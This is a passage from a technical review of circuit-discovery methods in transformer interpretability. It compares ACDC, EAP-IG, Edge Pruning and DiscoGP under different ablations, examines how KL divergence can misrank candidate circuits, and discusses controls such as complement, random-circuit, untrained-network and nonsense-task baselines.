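The ranking also differs. Edge-SP trains a mask, yet it comes last on IOI and fails on acronyms, where ACDC gets 85.5%. Its training was limited to 300 updates, and the experimenters then had to cut its mask to an exact size, so these results may understate what mask training can do. EAP-IG, which was absent from the 2025 comparison, does best on IOI. It also reaches at least 99.7% on all ten tasks in a set of small transformers built to contain known circuits, while plain EAP falls to 25.8% on one task. These results support Hanna and colleagues' case for averaging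 the gradients, but they don't show how EAP-IG's circuits would perform under zero ablation.

The row for Python documentation shows the risk of fixing a circuit's size in advance. In this task, a small model has to fill in the name of a function's argument. The published circuit has only 24 edges and agrees with the full model on 34% of prompts. Every method had to match that size, and none averaged above 37.2%. These scores mostly reflect the choice of 24 edges, which leaves little room for differences between the methods.

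The IOI prompts may make borrowed signals especially helpful to the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses a single template in which the person who receives the object is always named first, as in "Mary and John … John", so the right answer is always the first name. If the borrowed signals come from prompts with the same template, the removed parts can still supply a signal that favors the first name, whatever that name is, and the circuit only has to copy it.

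A circuit can also exploit word order when the removed parts are set to zero. All 15 templates that Yu and colleagues list put the repeated name first ("John and Mary … John"), so a circuit could score 100% by always copying the second name, without working out who gave the object. Chen and colleagues include both orders, and edges-only DiscoGP still averages 99.95%, so its success doesn't depend on that shortcut. No comparable result rules out the shortcut for the 2025 weight-pruning figure.

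### What density, ablation and objective each explain

The pairs of results that change the fewest things at once all come from Chen and colleagues. The accuracies are for IOI.

| What differs | What stays the same | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed signals, then zeros | ACDC and its threshold | 90.75%, 353 edges | 87.5%, 2,195 edges |
| Matching the whole vocabulary, then only the task's answer | Edge Pruning with borrowed signals | 96.95%, 499 edges | 98.65%, 320 edges |
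| ACDC, then edges-only DiscoGP | Zeros in the search and the test | 87.5%, 2,195 edges | 99.95%, 987 edges |

The choice of ablation has the largest effect. With zero ablation, ACDC needed six times as many edges for a slightly lower score. Results for the published IOI circuit also suggest this effect. The circuit agrees with the model on 99% of prompts when it receives borrowed signals, but Yu and colleagues describe it as near chance with zero ablation. The comparison is inexact because their 51.6% is the score of the circuit that ACDC found, which they treat as equivalent to the one Wang and colleagues worked out by hand. They give no separate score for the handmade circuit.

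The training objective affects accuracy and circuit size on both IOI and the Python task, but less on IOI. Edge Pruning normally tries to match the model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. When Chen and colleagues replaced that objective with DiscoGP's, which rewards only the task's answer, accuracy on IOI rose by 1.7 points and the circuit lost about a third of its edges. On the Python task, accuracy rose from 88.25% to 99.75% and the number of edges fell by half. A mask that has to match the whole vocabulary keeps edges for words that are irrelevant to the score.

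These runs all used borrowed signals, and Chen and colleagues note that the smaller circuits are also less able to work alone. A task-specific objective therefore does not replace training with zeros.

Comparing methods at a single density can make one look like a failure when it may just need a larger circuit. In 2024, Yu and colleagues varied the size of the IOI circuits and found that DiscoGP stayed almost perfect down to about 1% of the edges, or some 325, while the other methods lost accuracy at much larger sizes. Their main comparison therefore uses a size at which DiscoGP has more edges than it needs and ACDC has already failed.

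But extra edges don't help if the search picks the wrong ones. On irregular nouns after an adjective, ACDC kept 9.46% of the edges, its highest share in the 2025 table. Its accuracy was 50.2%, its lowest on any two-way task. Edge Pruning kept 12.9% of the edges on the same task and scored 56.3%.

In the last row of the table, ACDC used zero ablation and had more edges than DiscoGP, so neither zero ablation nor a shortage of edges can explain the 12-point gap. The two remaining differences are that ACDC selects edges by KL divergence while DiscoGP optimises for the answer, and that ACDC never revisits an edge it has removed while DiscoGP adjusts all edges together. Running ACDC with DiscoGP's objective would show how much each difference contributes.

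DiscoGP has the best evidence if the circuit has to work with everything outside it set to zero, and its edges-only version is enough unless the weights matter. If the removed parts can instead be filled in with activations from other inputs, EAP-IG is a sensible first choice because it is fast and did well at a fixed circuit size. ACDC with zeros is a reasonable baseline, but it is better to plot its accuracy against circuit density than to test it at a single threshold.

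### Larger models

All the scores above that use zeros are for GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. The best-known results for larger models use borrowed signals, so they don't show whether the circuits would work alone.

Bhaskar and colleagues applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B on a task that asks whether a logical expression such as "not False and True" is true. They found one circuit for prompts that explain the task in words and another for prompts that contain solved examples. Each circuit kept fewer than 1,600 of the model's 3.9 million edges (less than 0.04%) and came close to the full model's performance. This is strong evidence that mask training works at this scale, but much weaker evidence that 1,600 edges can evaluate a logical expression, because the millions of removed edges still carried signals from another prompt. ACDC's circuits for IOI grew sixfold when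 zeros replaced such signals, and CodeLlama's might grow too.

Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark compares more methods on more recent models, up to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and on tasks that include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions as well as IOI. It scores each method over a range of circuit sizes, which avoids the problem of relying on a single density. One measure gives higher scores to circuits that preserve more of the model's performance, and another to circuits that stay closer to the model's behaviour. Methods that estimate the effects of edges from gradients, such as EAP-IG, and methods that train masks both do well on the benchmark.

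This ranking agrees more with the high scores for EAP-IG in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* than with the 2025 comparison, where the only gradient-based estimate was plain EAP. But MIB replaces activations outside the circuit with activations from another input and measures normalised logit differences. It doesn't measure accuracy with those outside activations set to zero, so a method can lead the benchmark even if its circuits would answer no questions correctly under that test.

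## When output similarity prefers the circuit that performs worse

Running a search several times, with different prompts or random seeds, usually gives several circuits for the same task. Researchers often choose the one whose output has the lowest KL divergence from the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a preprint from October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested how often this method picks the circuit that reproduces fewer of the model's answers.

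### What counts as a misranking

Geng and colleagues always compare two circuits of the same size, and they measure each one twice:

1. They calculate its KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, with borrowed signals, averages or zeros in place of the removed parts.
2. They measure its agreement with the model on 100 other prompts, always with borrowed signals, as in their comparison of search methods.

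Call the circuit with the higher agreement B and the other one W. KL misranks the pair if

agreement(B) > agreement(W), but KL(M ‖ W) < KL(M ‖ B)

The difference in agreement is the loss from choosing by KL. The misranking rate is the share of all pairs that KL misranks, with ties counted as not misranked.

The two measures can disagree even under the same ablation. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10% on each of ten prompts.

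| | Probability of "Mary" | Agreement | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit 1 | 55% on all ten prompts | 100% | 0.293 |
| Circuit 2 | 90% on nine prompts, 45% on the tenth | 90% | 0.045 |

KL ranks circuit 2 higher, which counts as a misranking but isn't obviously a mistake. Circuit 2 matches the model perfectly on nine prompts, while circuit 1 is right only by narrow margins. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that small changes near a tie can flip an answer, but under their definition the circuit with higher agreement is always better.

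### Edited versions of known circuits

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited a published circuit without using a search method. They removed some of its parts at random and added the same number from elsewhere in the model. They replaced either a single part or between 5% and 75% of the circuit, and made 30 random versions at each size. For IOI, this gave 180 edited circuits, which form 16,110 pairs.

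The table gives the misranking rate for pairs of edited circuits, with the average loss among misranked pairs in brackets, in percentage points.

| Task | Borrowed signals | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Later year | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

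With borrowed signals, choosing by KL usually gives the better circuit. When it gives the worse one, the median loss across the four tasks is one point. Only 333 of all 50,535 pairs (0.7%) are misranked with a loss of five points or more. Under zero ablation, that share rises to 21%, and on the later-year task, choosing by KL gives the better circuit less than half the time.

Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment on their ten small transformers with known mechanisms. Misranking rates ranged from 0.7% to 16.3% with borrowed signals and from 8.4% to 70.2% with zero ablation. In one model, they compared the known mechanism with 30 edited circuits, each made by replacing three-quarters of the mechanism's edges. With borrowed signals, the known mechanism gave the model's answer 99.9% of the time, while the edited circuits gave it about 11% of the time. But with zero ablation, all 30 edited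 circuits had a lower KL divergence than the known mechanism.

### Circuits from real searches

Randomly damaged circuits differ more in quality than the circuits an experimenter would normally choose between, so Geng and colleagues also compared the circuits from their 30 runs of each search method. The table combines results from the four pretrained-model tasks.

| Method | Borrowed signals | Averages | Zeros |
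|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The rates are much higher with borrowed signals than for the edited circuits, but the losses are smaller. EAP-IG has the highest rate partly because its circuits perform so similarly. On IOI and the later-year task they average close to 100%, so there is little difference in performance for KL to detect.

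Multiplying the rate by the average loss gives the expected loss from choosing by KL instead of always picking the better circuit. With borrowed signals, this loss is between 0.2 and 0.3 points for every method. With zeros, it is about half a point for EAP-IG and ACDC, 1.8 points for EAP and 5 points for Edge-SP. The problem is therefore less serious than the headline range of 13.2% to 24.4% suggests.

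Some of these reversals are probably noise. Each agreement score comes from 300 runs (100 prompts with three sets of borrowed signals), so the median loss of 0.67 points in this experiment amounts to two runs. If two equally good circuits each disagreed with the model 5% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be at least 1.8 points. Real circuits share many errors, which would reduce the standard error, but two equally good circuits could still easily differ by 0.67 points, and KL would then "misrank" them about half the time. Geng and colleagues set no minimum loss for a misranking in either experiment.

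### Logit and probability differences

Replacing KL with logit difference or probability difference does not solve the problem. For pairs of circuits from the same search method with borrowed signals, KL misranks 18.0%, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. With zeros, all three misrank close to 40%. Requiring the three scores to agree does not guarantee the right choice either, since all three ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across the three ablations.

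KL and logit difference have similar totals but differ widely on individual tasks. When Geng and colleagues compared ACDC's 30 IOI circuits with the published circuit under zero ablation, KL misranked none of the pairs and logit difference misranked all 30. Among the edited IOI circuits under zero ablation, KL misranked 19.5% of pairs and logit difference misranked 78.7%. On the later-year task, KL misranked more pairs than logit difference, 53.4% compared with 24.6%.

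### What the zero-ablation figures measure

Geng and colleagues measure agreement with borrowed signals even when they calculate KL with zeros. Their zero-ablation figures therefore compare scores from two different ablations. A reversal in these figures could mean that KL is a poor guide to agreement, or that a circuit that does well with borrowed signals does badly with zeros.

The IOI result suggests the second explanation matters. A circuit gets an IOI prompt right if the logit difference is positive, so under zero ablation its average logit difference should be a fair guide to its accuracy. If this score reverses 78.7% of the pairs, the circuits that do best with borrowed signals probably often do worst with zeros.

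Someone who wants a circuit that works alone would therefore be wrong to treat agreement with borrowed signals as conclusive. Geng and colleagues never report agreement with zeros, so the experiment does not show that KL with zeros is bad at finding such circuits. Adding that measurement would have taken little extra work, since their zero-ablation runs already produced the answers.

The comparisons in which both measures use borrowed signals do not have this problem. They show that KL can favour a circuit with lower agreement under the same ablation, though usually not by much.

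### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to what they call context distortion. A circuit's parts receive altered inputs, so they compute something different than in the full model. One circuit may be less disrupted than another by the replacement signals, even borrowed ones, without being any closer to how the model normally works.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the idea. It proves that the measured effect of replacing one component's signal includes an interaction term, which depends on what the other components are doing. The term grows with the distance between the original and replacement signals, and is negligible if the model is nearly linear between them. The paper also found that such interactions in GPT-2's IOI circuit can hide or exaggerate a component's importance.

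*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published IOI circuit often gives the right name where the full model gives the wrong one. Adding some missing heads made the circuit reproduce 137 more of the model's errors. Many of these heads could cause errors without writing the wrong name to the output themselves, because they changed the inputs of heads already in the circuit that signal which name later heads should avoid. Transferring only this changed signal to the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

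A more worrying possibility is that replacement signals make the model use pathways that are inactive on normal prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes this from harmless departures from the model's normal states. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Liu and Chen looked for such pathways in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons being outside their normal range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention on subject–verb agreement. The low figures are reassuring, but Liu and Chen replaced the signal at a single point in the model, whereas isolating a circuit replaces signals at thousands of points.

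### The restoration experiment

If context distortion causes misrankings, restoring some of the circuits' normal inputs should correct them. Geng and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs from the search methods, each with a loss of at least 0.5 points, that KL misranked on both the validation and held-out prompts. Half of the pairs came from borrowed signals, a quarter from averages and a quarter from zeros.

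For each pair, they did the following:

1. Run the full model on the same prompts and store its signals.
2. Group the removed connections by the component that receives them.
3. Choose about 80% of these groups at random and restore their original signals in both circuits, wherever the circuit lacks the connection. Leave everything else as it was.
4. Check whether KL now favours the circuit that originally had the higher agreement. If so, restore the same connections on the held-out prompts and check again.
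5. Make ten attempts in total, then repeat with about 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, drawing from a set that worked at a previous level if there was one.

This corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that used borrowed signals. Restoring about 5% of the groups was enough in 60 cases, and these restorations typically involved one receiving component and 17 connections.

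The result shows that the ranking can depend on a small part of what the experimenter substitutes for the rest of the model. It is weaker evidence that restoring normal inputs makes KL rankings more accurate. Geng and colleagues restored signals only for misranked pairs, so they did not measure how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. They also state in an appendix that they ran no matched random controls.

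Such a control matters because many of these rankings are close. Among misranked pairs from the search methods with borrowed signals, the median gap in KL is only 0.04 nats on the pretrained-model tasks. Restoring signals also brings both circuits closer to the full model, and restoring all the missing signals would make both match it exactly, with a KL of zero. Near that point a tiny change can reverse the order, and Geng and colleagues count any lead above roughly a millionth of a nat as a correction.

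The number of attempts matters too. The first ten attempts, at the 80% level, corrected 92 cases. If a random restoration had a 22% chance of reversing any ranking, right or wrong, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed just as often. Checking the restoration on new prompts shows that it wasn't fitted to the validation prompts, but not that restoration favours the better circuit.

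A fair control would take 100 correctly ranked pairs with similar gaps in KL and make the same 50 attempts on each. If few rankings flipped, there would be a strong case that context distortion causes misranking. If 90 flipped, the experiment would mainly have shown that close rankings flip easily.

Zhang and colleagues did run a matched control in their work on the model's errors. The published IOI circuit reproduced 14.2% of the model's errors on new prompts, and adding selected heads at particular word positions raised this to 75.1%. Random additions with the same structure raised it to between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. The control was needed because even a typical random addition about doubled the original figure, though none came close to the selected one. This supports the view that specific missing inputs matter. It doesn't supply the control missing from the restoration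 experiment, because it tests additions to one circuit rather than how KL ranks two circuits.

### Choosing between candidate circuits

Researchers should measure a circuit's task performance directly and report it beside any similarity score. If the circuit is supposed to work alone, they should measure its accuracy on held-out prompts with all activations outside the circuit set to zero. Repeating the test with those activations replaced by averages or by activations from other prompts shows whether the choice of circuit depends on the ablation method. It probably does for many of the IOI circuits, and in those cases no single circuit is best for every purpose.

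Normalised faithfulness needs the same check. On the Python documentation task with borrowed signals, Zhang and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.87 for a 52-edge ACDC circuit and 0.84 for a 500-edge EAP-IG circuit. Weighting their results by how often the model is right and wrong gives an overall agreement of 53% for the first circuit and 66% for the second. Someone choosing by faithfulness alone would therefore pick the circuit whose agreement is 13 points lower, although this isn't a misranking in Geng and colleagues' sense because the circuits differ in size. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that normalised faithfulness is also unstable on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

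Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes many more than 100 prompts. If two circuits each get 5% of prompts wrong and their errors are unrelated, it takes about 3,800 prompts for a difference of one percentage point to equal two standard errors. An experimenter who uses accuracy to choose the circuit also has to measure its final accuracy on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for prompts that the full model gets right and wrong. GPT-2 small made only 884 errors on their 100,000 IOI test prompts, so a circuit could disagree with the model on all of those and still agree with it on 99.1% of the full set. With averages, the published circuit agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right but only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. With borrowed signals, it agrees on 91.2% and 40.6%, respectively.

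When several circuits have accuracies too close to tell apart, KL can still show which one best matches the model's confidence as well as its answers.

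## Controls: the rest of the model, random subnetworks, untrained networks and new inputs

A circuit can get 98% of the answers right with everything outside it set to zero and still reveal little about the model. The rest of the model, or most circuits of the same size, might do the task just as well. The search may have created the ability instead of finding it, or the circuit may exploit a quirk of the test prompts. Researchers can check these possibilities by testing the rest of the model, random subnetworks of the same size, circuits found by the same search in untrained networks, and the original circuit on new inputs.

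### The complement should lose the task

For the first comparison, the experimenter reverses the mask, setting the circuit to zero and leaving the rest of the model running, and measures accuracy on the same prompts. If the circuit contains all the parts that can perform the task, the rest of the model should do no better than guessing.

The complement test is the case of Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion in which K, the set of removed parts, is the whole circuit. Their circuit has 26 heads, so there are about 67 million possible choices of K, and the complement test covers only one.

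That means it takes little compute, but it can miss redundant parts. Suppose head S reads the names, and either head A or head B can turn S's signal into an answer. The circuit under test consists of S and A.

| What is running | Parts | Can it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | S and A | Yes |
| Complement | B | No, because B needs S |
| Circuit without A | S | No |
| Model without A | S and B | Yes |

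The circuit lacks B, even though it works alone and its complement fails. Only the last two rows show that B is missing, so it is worth adding a few smaller choices of K, such as all the heads that play the same role.

Yu and colleagues report complement accuracy under zero ablation for all five methods in their 2025 comparison. Guessing scores 50% on every task except PARAREL, where it scores close to zero.

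| Task | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning | Weight pruning | DiscoGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | 42.7 | 53.9 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| Pronoun number | 67.0 | 56.3 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 39.2 |
| Noun | 46.3 | 40.6 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 51.7 |
| Irregular noun | 39.3 | 38.3 | 48.0 | 53.6 | 47.2 |
| Noun after an adjective | 52.3 | 45.7 | 47.6 | 49.9 | 45.3 |
| Irregular noun after an adjective | 41.4 | 44.7 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 45.3 |
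| IOI | 50.6 | 55.2 | 49.9 | 57.5 | 49.2 |
| PARAREL facts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Most of these complements score near chance, including those of circuits that failed. ACDC's IOI circuit was 51.6% accurate alone, and its complement was 50.6% accurate. On PARAREL, the two figures were 1.0% and 0.6%. Neither the circuit nor its complement could do the task, so a complement near chance shows only that the model needs something in the circuit, not that the circuit contains the ability. The model might need no more than a constant that later components use.

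Testing the complement on a second task can help check for such general damage. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, trained models on tasks that combine two rules. In one task, the model has to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In each of the other three pictures, one shape is inside another and touches it. They then trained a weight mask to find a circuit for one rule, such as "inside", and ran both the circuit and its complement on examples of each rule. If the model handles the rules separately, the circuit should do better on "inside" and the complement on "touching". They found this pattern in many image and language models, though few separated the rules perfectly. For an IOI circuit, a similar test would run the complement on noun agreement. If it fails there too, removing the circuit may have damaged the model in general, although the two tasks could also share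 parts.

Of the 35 scores on two-way tasks, 23 are below chance (50%), and the lowest is 38.3%. With 1,000 prompts, a score of 39.2% would be almost seven standard errors below 50%, so it is unlikely to be sampling noise. The complement might contain information about the right answer but use it to favor the wrong one, in which case the circuit is incomplete. Or it might have a fixed preference, such as always choosing "themselves", on a set of prompts where that is right about 39% of the time. That preference wouldn't depend on the prompt, so it shouldn't count against the circuit.

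The second explanation seems likely for pronoun number, where the complements left by three methods scored between 39.2% and 40.3%. To check, the experimenter can calculate accuracy separately for prompts with singular and plural answers, then average the two. A fixed preference gives 100% on one group and 0% on the other, which average to 50%, while reversed information gives less than 50% on both.

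The result is also ambiguous if the complement can still do the task. The circuit may have left out parts that normally help to produce the answer, or those parts may be backups that do little until the main ones are removed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence of both. In Llama 2 7B, several pathways write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning, even when nothing has been removed. In the Hydra effect, named by McGrath and colleagues, other heads contribute more after an experimenter removes an important one.

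Measuring how much the surviving parts contribute to the answer before and after the removal helps to distinguish backups from parts of the normal mechanism that the circuit missed. The missed parts already contribute a lot in the intact model, while the contribution of backups grows only after the removal. Whether a circuit should include backups depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to disable an ability needs to find them all, but they matter less for explaining what the model does on a normal run.

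### Random circuits of the same size

The second comparison tests whether the choice of parts matters. The experimenter draws many random circuits with the same number of edges as the extracted circuit, applies the same ablation and scores them on the same prompts.

Makou and colleagues compared circuits for a copying task with random sets of edges. In this task, the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", where each letter stands for a random word, and has to continue with D. They used ACDC to extract circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using five sets of words that differed in how common the words were. Three runs for each combination of model and word set gave 75 circuits, and they compared each circuit with 100 random sets.

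Each of the 75 circuits outperformed all 100 of its random counterparts. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. In the smallest, two of the 15 circuits fell slightly short, at 73–76%. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases. In the other six, the model gave at most one correct answer in 225.

If a circuit beats 100 out of 100 random ones, we can be 95% confident that it is better than at least 97% of random circuits of that size. But these random circuits were easy to beat. Makou and colleagues drew edges uniformly from the whole model without requiring them to connect, so many may not have been on any path from input to output. A random circuit is also likely to lack any particular essential edge. In GPT-2 small, for example, several tasks depend on the edge from the input to the first MLP, and a random circuit with 3% of the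 edges has only a 3% chance of including it. A circuit could beat about 97 out of 100 random circuits with that edge alone.

The experiment also replaced the removed parts with borrowed signals. When Makou and colleagues used zeros instead, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance. When they used averages, the circuits scored between 14% and 68%. A circuit can therefore fail to work alone even when it beats every random baseline and the rest of the model can't do the task at all without it.

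The random circuits also need to be tested in the same way as the circuit itself. Some experimenters keep every outgoing edge of any component that contributes an edge to the circuit, instead of only the selected edges. Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Testing a circuit this way while restricting the random circuits to their own edges would give the circuit a large unfair advantage.

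In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used a harder baseline. They built each random circuit from complete paths between the input and the output, adding paths until it had enough edges. They then tested whether the published circuit was closer to the model than at least 90% of the random ones. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the published circuit has to be closer than at least 96 of them to pass.

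The published IOI and later-year circuits beat even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This comparison may be easier than the 90% figure suggests, because a random circuit that size would still lack roughly 96 of the 963 edges in the IOI circuit, and losing those could do a lot of damage. The circuits for Python documentation and induction (copying the continuation of a repeated sequence, as in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", followed by "ley") beat random circuits with 30% of the edges.

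Hsu and colleagues applied the same test to the circuits from their own method, which they describe as "80% more faithful" than random circuits with up to 60% of the model's nodes. The 80% is the share of random circuits that theirs beat, not the size of the difference. They repeated the sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits of each size, the sample is too small to show that a circuit beats more than 80% of random ones. A circuit that beat exactly 80% would still beat all ten about 11% of the time, which is above the usual 5% significance threshold.

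Random baselines are also useful when testing the removal of edges. Punzo and colleagues removed the 20 highest-ranked edges from each model they studied and compared the damage with that from removing other groups of 20 edges ranked between 21st and 200th, including both successive bands of the ranking and 100 random samples. No other group did as much damage in any model. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with edges from the whole model, because all the alternatives also ranked as fairly important.

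### Three stricter tests

Shi and colleagues also designed three tests of whether a circuit meets the ideal standard:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each get the higher score about half the time. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** the complement's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score on it.
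- **Minimality:** every edge in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its new edges and measured the change. They repeated this 10,000 times for IOI and the later-year task and 1,000 times for the others.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* gives results for six circuits. Two are the known circuits of Tracr models, and the other four come from models trained in the ordinary way.

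| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: share of "x" letters | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr: reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, IOI and later year, failed every test. Their failure on minimality is the easiest to interpret, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the later-year circuit's without much effect on faithfulness.

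Equivalence is a poor guide to whether a circuit can do the task. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on every prompt. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.99 on every prompt always gives the right answer, but it fails the equivalence test because it never beats the model. A circuit with 8 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half passes because it beats the model half the time, even though it is only 50% accurate.

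The independence test is more useful because it can detect information that accuracy misses. A complement that gets half of the answers right may still score higher on the prompts on which the full model scores higher, which suggests that some of the mechanism remains. But passing any of the three tests means only that the data did not provide significant evidence of a fault, and using fewer prompts makes a pass more likely. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

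They also compared removing each published circuit with removing random circuits of the same size. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the edges outside it. When the random circuits could contain any of the model's edges, removing the Python documentation circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one.

On IOI and the later-year task, removing the published circuit did more damage than removing the whole model, but only when the removed activations were replaced with activations from a corrupted prompt. Replacing all the activations this way makes the model answer the corrupted prompt, whereas if only the circuit's are replaced, other parts of the model can still push against the right answer. The effect disappeared when the activations were replaced with zeros, which is a point in favour of using zeros for complement tests.

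### Networks that never learned the task

Random circuits are not a sufficient control for methods that train a mask, because random circuits are not optimised. Training a mask adjusts thousands or millions of its entries until the network gives the right answers, and this could create an ability the model never had.

Suppose, for example, that five connections carry the same signal to a neuron, and their random weights are 0.7, −0.4, 0.9, −1.1 and 0.3. Keeping only the first and last multiplies the signal by 1, while dropping only the third multiplies it by −0.5, so changing the mask can reverse the neuron's response without changing any weights. Twenty connections would have more than a million subsets.

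Zhou and colleagues in 2019 and Ramanujan and colleagues in 2020 showed that this also works in full-sized networks by finding masks that gave good performance on image tasks while the weights were still random. This goes further than the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which the selected subnetwork still has to be trained.

Such results don't make every trained mask suspect. A large enough random network will contain something useful for almost any simple task, just as a large enough trained one will. The question is whether the trained model needs far fewer parts, and the control has to measure that:

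1. Take the same architecture with random weights.
2. Train a mask on it with the same prompts, number of steps and penalty for size.
3. Plot accuracy against density for both networks, and compare them at the density of the circuit.

DiscoGP's fidelity loss rewards agreement with the full model's answers. An untrained model's answers are arbitrary, so for this control the mask should be trained on the correct answers instead.

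The untrained-network control matters most for weight masks. They have thousands of times as many entries as edge masks in GPT-2 small, so optimizing them can much more easily create a new mechanism. Yu and colleagues' main comparison does not include an untrained GPT-2, so it doesn't show how much of weight pruning's 98.4% on IOI a mask could achieve without pretraining. Masks over edges alone do about as well, which is mildly reassuring, but their 32,491 entries still allow a lot of choice.

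Lepori and colleagues repeated their mask training on randomly initialised models. Published examples of this control for language-model circuits are hard to find. Punzo and colleagues report a comparison with "random initializations", but this refers to rerunning their search on a fully trained model with three random seeds and different prompts. The resulting circuits overlapped heavily, which shows that the search is stable but not that it finds structure learned in pretraining.

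*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a related control on features, a search of trained models and untrained copies for small groups of dimensions that respond to particular kinds of words. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | Untrained | Trained | Untrained features that reach 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
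| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

The untrained models score well above 0.5 because similarities between the input embeddings remain after random processing. Chance is therefore too low a baseline for Mistral, where the untrained model already has more than half of the trained model's apparent advantage over chance. The same could happen with circuits, especially on tasks that can be answered from the last word of the prompt alone.

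### Nonsense tasks and weight-sparse models

An untrained network lacks the useful parts of a trained model, so as a control it can't show whether a mask has combined those parts in a way the trained model never does. Keeping the trained model and replacing the task with a nonsense one avoids this problem.

The best evidence comes from a dispute over models designed to be easy to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) proposed training transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, then pruning them on narrow tasks. The resulting circuits are small enough to follow by hand, so the approach seemed to avoid much of the difficulty of interpreting ordinary models.

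A 2026 replication mostly confirmed that these models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones, but it also found that the pruning could produce a circuit for a nonsense task that no model would learn. In the original task, the model continues a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For this version, pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes (here, single activations rather than whole heads) that was more than 95% accurate.

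The real task took only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the pruning did benefit from what the model had learned. But a 30-node circuit for the real task would prove little, because a circuit of that size can also perform a nonsense task. The control therefore gives an upper limit on how large a circuit can be for its success to count as evidence. A similar check for IOI would be to train a mask that makes GPT-2 small give the repeated name a higher probability than the correct one, which the full model almost never does. If a mask of the usual density could do that, near-perfect scores on the real task would be much less impressive.

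The replication also compared the internal workings of the pruned and original models. On the pronoun task, one head in the original model attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit has no parts for directing attention, so the same head attends equally to every word. The head still works because the only remaining value signals respond almost only to names. In another circuit, a node separated questions from statements, but it did not do so in the original model.

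Zero ablation seems to have made this worse. The replication used zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits than averages, but averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Part of the problem is that layer normalisation amplifies the remaining signal when most of the network is set to zero. When the experimenter fixed layer normalisation's rescaling at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing it improved performance on new kinds of prompts in one model but worsened it in a smaller one.

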